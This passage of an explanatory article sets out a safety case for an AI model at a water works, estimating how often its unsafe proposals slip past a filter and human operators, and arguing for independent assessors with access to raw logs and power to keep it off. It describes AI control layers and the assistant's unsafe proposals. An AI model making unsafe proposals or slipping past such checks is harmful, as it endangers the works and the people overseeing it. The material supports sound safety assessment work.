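| The assistant makes no more than ten unsafe proposals a year | Log of the trial without authority | The trial included no storms |

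Multiplying the last four figures gives 0.00125 a year, which meets the target. The case should also state how much depends on small samples. The results from the planted requests are consistent with operators missing 69% of what gets past the filter, and the six-month log is consistent with 23 unsafe proposals a year. Using both figures gives about 0.004 a year, twice the tolerable frequency. More filter tests would not resolve either uncertainty, but the works could extend the trial, improve the trip or start with a range of inflows that gives fewer opportunities for dangerous proposals.

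Simulation can also support the case by showing, for example, that the trip copes with a thousand combinations of inflow and demand in a simulated tank. Engineers still need to time the real valve, even if the trip passes those tests and the control program has a small execution gap.

One danger is that people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

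Independent review is the usual remedy. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 introduces requirements for the independence of the people who verify, validate, audit and assess a system. At the works, the assessor should not report to the manager who wants the assistant in service by summer. The assessor also needs access to the raw logs, including those from nights the project team excluded from its results, and the authority to keep the assistant switched off.
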